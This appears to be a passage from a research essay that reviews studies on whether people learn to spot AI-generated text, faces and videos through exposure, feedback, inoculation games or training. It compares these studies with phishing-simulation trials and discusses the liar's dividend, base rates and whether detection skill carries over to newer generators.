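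The feedback group became significantly more accurate, and their confidence began to match their performance more closely. General suspicion can't explain this, because every pair contained exactly one AI text, so participants couldn't call everything fake. Participants started with wrong ideas about AI writing, such as how rigid its style would be or how readable, and feedback helped correct these ideas. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

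Feedback alone helped people with Czech texts but not with images. The design of the tasks may explain the difference. Milička and colleagues used one model and one prompt throughout, so a pattern someone noticed in the third pair would probably still be there in the tenth. They also measured improvement on the same kind of material people practiced on. The deepfake images came from several sources and had different kinds of errors, so people had less opportunity to find a pattern and reuse it. Comparing two texts side by side is also easier than judging one alone. Outside an experiment, people see output from many generators, one item at a time, which is closer to the image task.

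Social media users get some feedback, such as when commenters point out a fake or a platform labels it. But it often comes after the viewer has scrolled on, and it only covers fakes that somebody noticed. The most convincing fakes, which would be the most useful to learn from, are the least likely to be corrected. Viewers who never hear that they were wrong can keep trusting a bad rule, such as that AI images always have strange hands.

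### People who use chatbots every day

The strongest evidence that people can learn to spot AI-generated content without being taught comes from people who use AI generators. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English nonfiction articles and say which ones AI had written. They gave the freelancers no training and never told them which answers were wrong.

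Four of the readers didn't use language models for writing, if they used them at all. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, so they were close to guessing. Five others often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. On the same 60 articles, they caught about 93% of the AI ones and mistook only about 4% of the human ones for AI. Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. It was more accurate than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI articles or told the model to make them sound more human.

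These differences are far larger than anything in the inoculation experiments. They might come from using AI or from who the users are. The first round had five readers, one of whom used AI daily for editing and scored almost perfectly. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well, which makes it less likely that the first reader was a fluke. But people who edit and write for a living probably notice more about prose than most, whether or not they use a chatbot. The study had no comparison group of professional writers who avoided AI, and nobody tested these five AI users before they started using it.

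The experts' explanations suggest that they learned at least part of the skill by using AI. They knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the other readers suspected any fancy word. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, while the other readers believed the opposite. General editing experience probably would not teach these things. One expert who relied heavily on vocabulary did worse on articles by Anthropic's Claude, which that expert had never used. But three other experts who had never used Claude caught nearly all of its articles.

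The experts also had a form of feedback that readers of a news feed lack. People who spend hundreds of hours editing ChatGPT's drafts are practicing on text they know is AI-written, and they have a professional reason to look closely at its flaws. People who make their own clips in a video app also know the source, but people who see those clips reposted elsewhere don't have that advantage. If the skill comes from using a model, then releasing one helps the people who work with it much more than those who only see its output. Milička and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the time people spent online or on their smartphones did not predict how well they detected AI text.

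OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, while the study was running, and in the later rounds the researchers tested the experts on articles by its Pro version. Four of the five experts remained reliable. The fifth had caught at least 87% of the fakes in each earlier round, but caught 17% of these, and none once the researchers had asked the model to sound more human. This expert had come to treat informal writing as a sign of a human author. The study had only five experts and used models from 2024, so it can't show how common such a drop would be among users of today's chatbots.

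### Harmless fakes in the inbox

Employers have run something like an early-release policy for years. Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment or giving away a password. Many organizations send staff harmless imitations without warning and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. Large trials of this practice last for months and measure what people do during an ordinary working day, which the deepfake experiments don't.

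Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The page explained the exercise, pointed out the cues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes. The other half saw no such page.

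The half with the training page did worse. They clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions in the other half. This may be because the page reassured them. In a survey at the end of the trial, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack. However, only 151 people completed the survey. Employees were also free to close the page without reading it, so the trial doesn't show that compulsory lessons would fail.

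A warning on the email itself worked far better. The company added one to the simulated emails it sent to a randomly chosen two thirds of employees, and they clicked about two thirds less often than the rest. That result may overstate how well warnings work, because the company put them only on simulated emails, so employees could have learned that a warning always meant an exercise.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Over eight months, every employee received one simulated phishing email in each round. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, and each group got a different kind. Control group employees who clicked saw an ordinary error message that didn't mention phishing, so they had no immediate way of knowing the email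 was fake.

Training helped slightly this time, with the trained groups failing 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of employees fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had failed at least once, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

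Few employees absorbed the training. More than half of the visits to a training page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who were assigned one and didn't complete it, but they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several non-interactive lessons were more likely to fail again. Ho and colleagues note that this could partly reflect selection, since only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several.

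This kind of selection affects most company data on phishing, because only people who click get trained. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for it statistically, using records of 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of simulated phishing. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. Even so, clicking and seeing the training page appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

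The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks, the opposite of what one would expect if people had learned to recognize them. Hydari and colleagues suspect that mistakes without consequences can embolden people. Pages that urged staff to report suspicious emails, or explained how such emails play on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the problem. These estimates are less reliable than the results of the randomized trials because they depend on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between employees.

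The most encouraging trial for the release argument suggests that fakes work as reminders. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, studied 4,554 employees who received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Training reduced later failures, but a simple notice about the consequences of failing worked at least as well. The researchers concluded that people benefited from being reminded of the threat and learned little from the training's content. A wave of obvious deepfakes might similarly remind the public that fakes exist, even if it taught nobody how to recognize one. The researchers warn that the improvement from reminders may be short-lived.

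### How far does email resemble synthetic media?

Every employee in these trials received simulated phishing, so the trials measure what training adds to exposure and can't show whether the exposure itself made people safer. Many people still fell for fakes after repeated exposure, and a page of advice after a mistake helped little or did harm.

Email also differs from synthetic media in ways that make a direct comparison risky. A phishing email asks the recipient to do something, and the recipient can check the sender's address or the link. Those clues stay useful from year to year because attackers usually can't send from the real address, while artifacts in images and video disappear as generators improve. In this respect, fakes are easier to learn to spot in email, so the weak results there are discouraging for synthetic media.

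People also fall for phishing and deepfakes for different reasons. Lain and colleagues found in the 2024 trial that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, and less because they lack knowledge. In a deepfake experiment, participants are already looking for fakes and still miss them, so knowing what to look for can help more. That may be why a short explanation improved detection of deepfake images by several points, while training pages barely changed what people did with email. The gains in deepfake experiments could therefore shrink when people are busy with something else.

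People may learn more from an early release of synthetic media than these trials taught employees, who had probably heard about phishing many times already. Someone who doesn't know that a phone app can produce a realistic video of a stranger has more to learn from the first such video they see, provided they find out it was fake. Most of that benefit would come from the first few examples, and people could get it from a news report as easily as from a public release.

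## Do people become better judges or only more suspicious?

Psychologists disagree about what inoculation improves. Supporters say it teaches people to tell manipulative content from reliable content. Critics who reanalyzed some of the same experiments concluded that it mostly teaches them to distrust everything. If the critics are right about these carefully designed lessons, mere exposure to fakes will probably do no better.

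### The dispute over Bad News

Most of the argument concerns Bad News, a browser game in which players pose as fake news producers. In the first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before it. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a related game. They found that when the true and fake headlines were comparable, players became more inclined to call any headline false but no better at telling true from fake.

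Participants in such studies often rate headlines on a scale from 1 to 7, so there is no single threshold for calling one fake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which treats each point on the scale as a possible threshold. For each threshold, the analyst calculates the shares of true and fake headlines that a participant rated at least that high. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it measures discernment. The area equals the chance that a participant rates a random true headline above a random fake one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment. When someone becomes more suspicious of everything, the points move along the curve and the area stays roughly the same. Unlike d′, this measure doesn't assume two bell curves of equal width.

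A simpler measure is the gap between people's average ratings of true and fake items, which is close to what Roozenbeek and colleagues used in their video experiments. This is better than using ratings of fakes alone, but Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game* that suspicion can still distort it. Suppose someone would rate true headlines 8 and fake ones 5, but the scale stops at 7. The recorded gap is 2. If that person becomes two points more suspicious of everything, the ratings fall to 6 and 3 and the gap grows to 3, although the person's judgment hasn't improved.

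A reanalysis of Basol and colleagues' Bad News experiment with 198 people showed a medium-sized shift toward calling headlines false (d = 0.47). The gain in discernment was tiny (d = 0.09) and could easily be due to chance.

Discernment did improve in two of the reanalyzed data sets, but both have problems. The first evaluation of the game, with about 14,000 players, paired fake headlines that the researchers had invented with true headlines from widely covered stories. Players gave the true ones nearly the highest possible ratings before they started, which left little room to measure a change. In the other data set, from an Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues with 1,002 participants, discernment rose by d = 0.45. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier.

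Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discernment nor suspicion changed significantly. By their calculation, the data were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one. But people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so easier headlines can't fully explain the Indian result. The new study had no control group, and each test contained only two true headlines, which is very few for measuring how people treat true news.

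*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) provides further independent evidence. Four teams repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with a larger number of true tweets. Playing the game again lowered belief in false tweets, but it also lowered belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the problem by adding a short exercise to the end of the game. The team included the game's developers. Players rated more headlines, then learned whether each rating was correct and which manipulation technique, if any, the headline used. In two laboratory experiments with 512 people in total, those who got this feedback were better at identifying both misinformation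 and real news a week later.

The team also tested the exercise inside the public versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Most of the improvement there came from players judging real news more accurately. In the largest test, with 2,558 Bad News players, the game without feedback didn't improve discernment and made players more suspicious (d = 0.35), as the critics had described. With feedback, suspicion rose less (d = 0.16) and discernment improved very slightly (d = 0.06). The best result came from a later test with 882 players, who improved in discernment (d = 0.19) and became slightly less suspicious. The researchers couldn't randomly assign players in these public tests, so the comparisons are weaker than those in the laboratory.

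Feedback did not help people identify deepfake images in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, where participants learned only whether they had judged each image correctly. Leder's players also got an explanation of which technique to look for.

Studies that look beyond the games are more favorable to inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 comparisons and found that inoculation slightly improved how well people judged credibility (d = 0.20, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.28), but found no reliable effect on their willingness to share misinformation.

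The inoculation researchers' main reply applies the critics' own framework to more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Its hierarchical model estimated the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

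The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found this persuasive enough to lean back toward thinking that inoculation works. But all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw that more experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix. For instance, if their fake headlines had unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, people could have learned to spot those signs without getting much better at judging real misinformation.

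Part of the disagreement may come from the comparisons each side made. The critics relied largely on changes in players' test results from before the game to after it, while Simchon and colleagues compared inoculated people with control groups. Taking a test twice can itself make people warier. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues, Bad News players became far more suspicious (d = 1.40), but people who played Tetris instead also became more suspicious (d = 0.55). Even allowing for this, the shift among Bad News players was large. Inoculation can probably produce a small gain in discernment, and lessons that explain the technique seem to do so more reliably than Bad News alone.

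Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game might fall short because it spends most of its time on how misinformation works and very little on what reliable news looks like. Some of the signs it teaches also appear in true reports. Respectable newspapers sometimes publish polarizing coverage, for example, so someone who learns to distrust polarizing language will reject some accurate stories.

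### Warnings that lower belief in true news

Stafford cites a second study against inoculation, but it tested other measures. In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a pair of Facebook-style posts. The posts contained fact checks, media literacy tips or news about the spread of misinformation, depending on the group, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated two false statements and three true ones for accuracy on a four-point scale.

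In the United States, five of the six kinds of post lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact checks significantly improved discernment. These effects had disappeared a week later. In Poland, four kinds of post lowered belief in true statements, while only the fact checks lowered belief in false ones. The Hong Kong results were not statistically significant.

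The posts about the spread of misinformation are the most relevant to early release, because many people first hear about a new generator through alarmed news coverage. In Poland, posts that described the threat of misinformation but not its rarity made people worse at telling true statements from false ones. The effect was small and the test had only five statements, so this is weak evidence of lasting damage, but it does suggest that publicity about fakes can harm people's judgment.

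### Mistakes about genuine images

Training people to recognize AI-generated faces can have a similar drawback. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested three training strategies in an online experiment with 237 people. Pointing out artifacts or showing how a generator makes faces raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5, according to the summary in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026).

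When half of the faces are fake, the training raises average accuracy by about 7.5 points. If a share p of the faces is fake, the training prevents about 20p mistakes per 100 faces and causes 5(1 − p) new ones. People therefore make more mistakes after the training than before it if fewer than one face in five is fake. They could avoid this by demanding stronger evidence before calling a face fake, but the training would have to teach them to do so.

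Kamali and colleagues reported a very different pattern among 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, listened to a 30-minute presentation by an expert, and then judged 40 more. Nearly every AI-generated image in the collection was matched with a photograph of a similar scene. The analysts had no time limit and spent an average of 27 seconds on each image. According to the paper, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. It rose by 14.2 points on real photographs but by only 4 points on AI-generated images, and the gain on AI-generated images could be due to chance.

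The gain on real photographs is probably much smaller than that. One group of analysts saw image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the reverse order. Suppose the training adds t points to accuracy on both sets, and A is easier than B by e points. The first group's accuracy then changes by t − e and the second group's by t + e. Averaging the two changes gives t, the effect of the training. The paper instead uses an interaction term, the difference between the two changes. This equals 2e, so it measures the difference in difficulty between the sets, not the effect of the training.

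Averaging the two groups' changes from the published regression results gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images, 3 points on real photographs and 5 or 6 points overall. These figures fit the researchers' separate signal detection analysis better than the published gains of 4 points on AI-generated images and 14 on photographs. In that analysis, d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, rose by 0.36. Analysts also became slightly more inclined to call images AI-generated, though that change could be chance. If the published gains were right, they should have become less inclined to do so.

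The table compares changes in accuracy across these experiments, in percentage points.

| Training | Fake images | Genuine images |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, faces | nearly +20 | −5 |
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | +13 | −4 |
| Geissler and colleagues, repeat study | +13 | almost 0 |
| Kamali and colleagues, as published | +4 | +14 |
| Kamali and colleagues, recalculated | about +8 | about +3 |

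The analysts' training still seems to have improved their discernment without obviously making them worse at recognizing genuine images. Its content may explain why. The expert showed them 50 AI-generated images from three generators, along with seven photographs with ordinary flaws such as compression marks or poor focus. The analysts learned that a flaw doesn't prove an image is synthetic and that they shouldn't rely on any single cue. They also saw many kinds of scene, while Chen and colleagues tested people only on faces. The training lasted half an hour, much longer than most online lessons.

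However, an experiment with 32 people can't rule out a small loss of accuracy on genuine photographs. All the analysts took the second test after the training, so some of the gain could come from practice. They also worked carefully in a supervised session, which is far easier than judging photographs on a phone on a crowded train.

Before the training, analysts who used generative AI every day mistook 18.5% of real photographs for AI-generated ones, while those who rarely used it mistook 40.5%. Each group had only about ten people, and daily users may differ in other ways. Still, Russell and colleagues found the same pattern for text, where regular users of language models mistook human writing for AI output far less often than other readers did.

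### What fakes do to trust

Even a fake that convinces few people can leave many unsure what to believe. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested this in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) by showing 2,005 people in the UK a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the full clip, which ends by revealing that the actor Jordan Peele supplied the voice. The others saw one of two excerpts without the reveal.

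The excerpts didn't make significantly more people believe that Obama had said the words. But a little over a third of those who saw an excerpt were unsure, compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the full clip. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less. That link is a statistical association, and the experiment had no group that saw no deepfake. It still supports the distinction between exposure and teaching, because the same fake caused less uncertainty when it came with an explanation.

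Uncertainty can also help people with something to hide, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend." It grows as the public learns that convincing fakes exist, so an awareness campaign can increase it even if no new deepfakes appear.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real misconduct by politicians and then saw a response invented for the study. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation got more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic mostly failed against video evidence, and it didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

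The difference between text and video matters for early release. In those experiments, people still treated video as strong evidence, which protected them from false claims that real footage was fake. The study came out before Sora reached the public, and video may have lost some of that authority since. Dishonest politicians benefit when the public has learned to say "that could be AI." If people learn this from a staged release before fakes of that quality are common, politicians can exploit the liar's dividend earlier too.

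Distrust can also lead people toward better sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports a field experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and they trusted the news less (by 0.1), including the newspaper itself.

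Yet they used the newspaper more. Daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterward. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, or about a one-third drop in the number of people leaving. Campante and colleagues explain this by arguing that when fakes become more common, a source that checks its material becomes more valuable compared with the alternatives, even if readers trust every source a little less.

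This is the best evidence in favor of some suspicion, because the researchers measured what people did over several months as well as what they said. But the participants already read a newspaper with a reputation for checking its stories. Someone who gets most of their news from anonymous accounts may have no such source to turn to. The result also shows that visits can rise even as trust falls, so we can't tell from the experiment whether readers came to hold more accurate beliefs. A larger trial with the same newspaper's subscribers, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), may show whether the effect on reading habits recurs.

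### When suspicion is reasonable

Becoming more suspicious is sometimes reasonable. When fakes become more common, a person should need less evidence to doubt a clip. How much less depends on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the items that person sees.

A hypothetical viewer catches 75% of fakes and wrongly flags 30% of genuine items. The table shows how this viewer would judge 1,000 items at different base rates of fakes.

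| Share of items that are fake | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30 | 288 | 9% |
| 20% | 150 | 240 | 38% |
| 50% | 375 | 150 | 71% |

The viewer's skill is the same in every row, but nine out of ten accusations are wrong when 4% of items are fake, and most are right when half are fake. Laboratory tests usually resemble the last row, but *Echoes of Doubt* cites research suggesting that people encounter misinformation online less often than commonly assumed. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that an intervention which lowers belief in all news would probably do more harm than good at that prevalence.

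If a is the harm from dismissing a genuine item and b is the harm from believing a fake, it makes sense to dismiss an item when the chance that it is fake exceeds a/(a + b). In the earlier example of a call from the bank, suppose that hanging up and ringing back costs the equivalent of $10, while a successful fraud costs $10,000. Hanging up is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is more than about 0.1%. For news footage, where rejecting the truth may be as harmful as accepting a lie, the threshold is closer to 50%.

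Dismissing a real image can sometimes do more harm than believing a fake one. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when a social media account posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Had the picture been genuine, ignoring it could have killed people. A public that has learned to dismiss alarming images would be in more danger when one is real.

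Network Rail sent someone to look instead of trusting or dismissing the picture. Suspicion does the least harm when it leads to a check like this. But Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate misinformation made people more likely to believe it. People need to know where to check, and they don't learn that from seeing a lot of deepfakes.

The best argument for early release here is that it might help people adjust their expectations before fakes become common, rather than after they have been deceived. But the adjustment has to be selective. People should assume that every clip in the Sora app is synthetic, but not that every picture is synthetic in a newspaper that verifies its images. Learning how hard it is to recognize AI-generated images made the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers trust their own newspaper a little less, although nothing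 about its reporting had changed.

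## Does practice on older generators help against newer ones?

Skills that people learn on today's fakes protect them later only if those skills still work on newer generators' output. Counting fingers, for example, is of little use once generators draw hands properly. An outdated rule can even do harm, because someone who checks the hands and finds nothing wrong may trust the picture more than someone who never checked. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research in which many people relied on outdated cues to judge AI-generated faces and were overconfident.

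### How artifacts change

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the visible flaws in 500 AI-generated faces, 100 from each of five generators. StyleGAN2 (2020), StyleGAN3 (2021) and GRAM-HD (2023) are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces images, a second learns to tell them from photographs, and the second's output is used to improve the first. SD3.5, which Stability AI released in 2024, is a diffusion model that removes noise step by step, as Sora does. The fifth is the image generator that OpenAI offered with GPT-5 in 2025. The table lists some of these flaws and the share of each generator's faces that had them.

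| Artifact | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | SD3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed teeth or the wrong number of them | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Eyeglasses with mismatched sides* | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Mismatched earrings* | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Abnormal skin pattern | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none |
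| Hair fused with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Oversimplified background | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% | over 50% | 20–50% |
| Overly smooth skin | none | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
| Overly perfect, idealized style | none | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |

\* Share of the images that show eyeglasses or earrings.

The full list has 18 artifacts, and 13 of them occur in StyleGAN2's faces. Ten of those 13 also occur in SD3.5's faces, often less frequently, but only two occur in GPT-5's. So a person who had learned every StyleGAN2 flaw would have very little to look for in a GPT-5 face, and would not know its most common flaw, which is looking too perfect.

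Practice is more likely to help when the generators resemble each other. All five artifacts in GPT-5's faces also occur in SD3.5's, so practice on SD3.5 might help with GPT-5 even though practice on StyleGAN2 would not. These comparisons are somewhat rough because a different person labeled each generator's images. One researcher reviewed all the labels, but some of the differences found between generators may still be due to how each person labeled.

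### General and specific lessons

Guo and colleagues then used the catalogue to teach people. They recruited 524 participants online and randomly assigned each to one generator and one kind of lesson. The general lesson was a five-minute video about the flaws of all five generators, followed by ten practice questions. The specific lesson was a one-to-three-minute video about only the generator the participant would be tested on, with five practice questions. Both lessons explained the correct answer to each question.

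Before and after the lesson, participants judged ten single faces as real or fake. They also looked at ten pairs and picked the real face in each. The faces in the second test were new. This is how accuracy changed on single faces:

| Generator | General lesson | Specific lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% to 77.3% | 70.0% to 83.3% |
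| SD3.5 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

The general lesson helped somewhat with the older generators, but it made almost no difference with GPT-5, and people did worse with SD3.5 after taking it. The specific lesson helped with every generator, and its effect had faded little at a follow-up five months later.

People who took the general lesson caught more of the GPT-5 fakes but also rejected more of the genuine photographs, and the two changes canceled out in overall accuracy. With SD3.5, they had already caught over 90% of the fakes, so there was little to gain, and overall accuracy fell by 6.8 points. Since half the single faces were genuine, this implies that accuracy on genuine photographs fell by something like 14 points. The specific lesson caused no significant drop in accuracy on genuine photographs for any generator.

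A plausible explanation is that the general lesson gave people many rules that didn't apply. For example, someone taught to suspect mismatched earrings and oddly shaped teeth will find both in some genuine photographs, but not in faces generated by GPT-5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixture of artifacts may also have overloaded people.

The results for pairs, where general suspicion can't affect the score, support this. After the general lesson, accuracy on StyleGAN3 pairs rose from 67.5% to 81.6%. On GPT-5 pairs it rose only from 80.8% to 85.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

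Each group had only about 50 people, and those who received the specific lesson on GPT-5 happened to start seven points ahead of those who received the general one. On single faces, the advantage of the specific lesson was still statistically clear for SD3.5 (14.8 points) and GPT-5 (11.3 points), but not for the three GANs.

A more important limit for the argument about early release is that nobody learned only about an old generator and then faced a new one, because the general lesson covered all five. That lesson included examples from the generator people were about to see, which an early release couldn't do, yet it still didn't help with GPT-5. This makes it doubtful that lessons about StyleGAN2 alone would have helped, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

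### Has anyone trained people on one generator and tested them on another?

No published experiment seems to have trained people on images from an older generator and then tested them on images from a clearly newer one. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), the most promising training study of that year, used StyleGAN3 for both the lessons and the tests.

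The training focuses on the general impression a face makes rather than on artifacts. In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues explain that AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People notice these qualities but draw the wrong conclusion. They assume an odd-looking face is fake, even though real faces are more often odd.

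At the Australian National University (ANU), 45 participants rated about 100 faces on the six qualities. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated but not how the qualities related to this. The participants then saw three new faces at a time, two real and one fake, and had to pick the fake. Accuracy rose from 40% before training, not much above the 33% expected from guessing, to 80% after, and every participant improved. People who took the test twice without training did not show the same gain. A Canadian laboratory replicated the result.

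This is also one of the few cases where people learned from labeled examples without an explanation of their flaws. They saw far more examples than the ten practice images in Geissler and colleagues' experiment, and rating each face made them look at qualities that mattered.

Amy Dawel and colleagues suggest that general impressions may be a more durable defense than artifacts because those impressions reflect a bias inherent in generative AI. Dawel, who led the research, says in ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that the team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces.

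Practice on older generators might help against newer ones. The "overly perfect" look that Guo and colleagues found in most SD3.5 and GPT-5 faces could be a more obvious form of the symmetry and attractiveness that Dawel's participants learned to notice in StyleGAN3 faces. If so, what they learned would transfer to newer generators and might even be easier to apply. But a user can ask a newer generator for a plain, lopsided face, and a developer can change the default style in the next version. Judging faces by how perfect they look would also make heavily edited portraits of real people seem suspicious.

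Other recent training studies don't answer the question either. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) also trained people on GAN faces. After a short lesson on artifacts, typical participants detected the fakes with only 51% accuracy, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a lesson raised accuracy by 3.7 points but made people worse at recognizing real faces. That study left the effect on individual generators to future research.

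The closest thing to a test of transfer is a study of text by Russell and colleagues. Four of its five regular chatbot users could still reliably identify AI-written articles when a newer OpenAI model wrote them. But these readers used chatbots for their own work, so the result is weak evidence about people who only see fakes made by others.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy because Guo and colleagues already have a separate lesson for each generator. They could give one group the StyleGAN3 lesson, another the GPT-5 lesson and a third no lesson, then test everyone on GPT-5 faces. An experiment with clips from the first Sora and Sora 2 would test the release argument more directly, because both come from one developer.

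### What happens to software detectors

Automatic detectors trained on older generators have been tested on newer ones many times, and they usually do poorly. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluates seven established detectors that had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier video collections. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing would score 50%. On new videos from nine recent generators, the detectors' average score for each generator was between 43.9% and 57.3%.

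*Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) reports similar results for still images. On average, detectors trained on older forgeries caught fewer than half of the faces from eight recent generators, but a new detector adapted well when given a few labeled examples from those generators.

People can use general knowledge that detection software of this kind lacks, but Guo's participants also adapted quickly when they got relevant examples. A video of at most three minutes and five practice questions raised accuracy on single GPT-5 faces by 12 points. If people can learn a new generator's flaws that quickly, having practiced on its predecessor may save them very little time. Early practice would matter mainly in the weeks between the new generator's release and the first lesson about it, or for people the lesson never reaches.

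### Are newer fakes harder to spot?

Some newer fake faces have been easier to detect than older ones, contrary to the release argument's premise that early fakes are easy and later ones hard. Before any training, Guo's participants judged single faces correctly about 57% of the time when the fakes came from the older StyleGAN2, compared with about 78% for GPT-5 and 89% for SD3.5.

Other studies of images fit this pattern. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 on real portraits and AI portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants averaged 85% accuracy, although they weren't told the answers during the main test. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that over 12,500 players of an online quiz were right 62% of the time.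 Players misjudged images from GANs most often, 55% of the time, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025).

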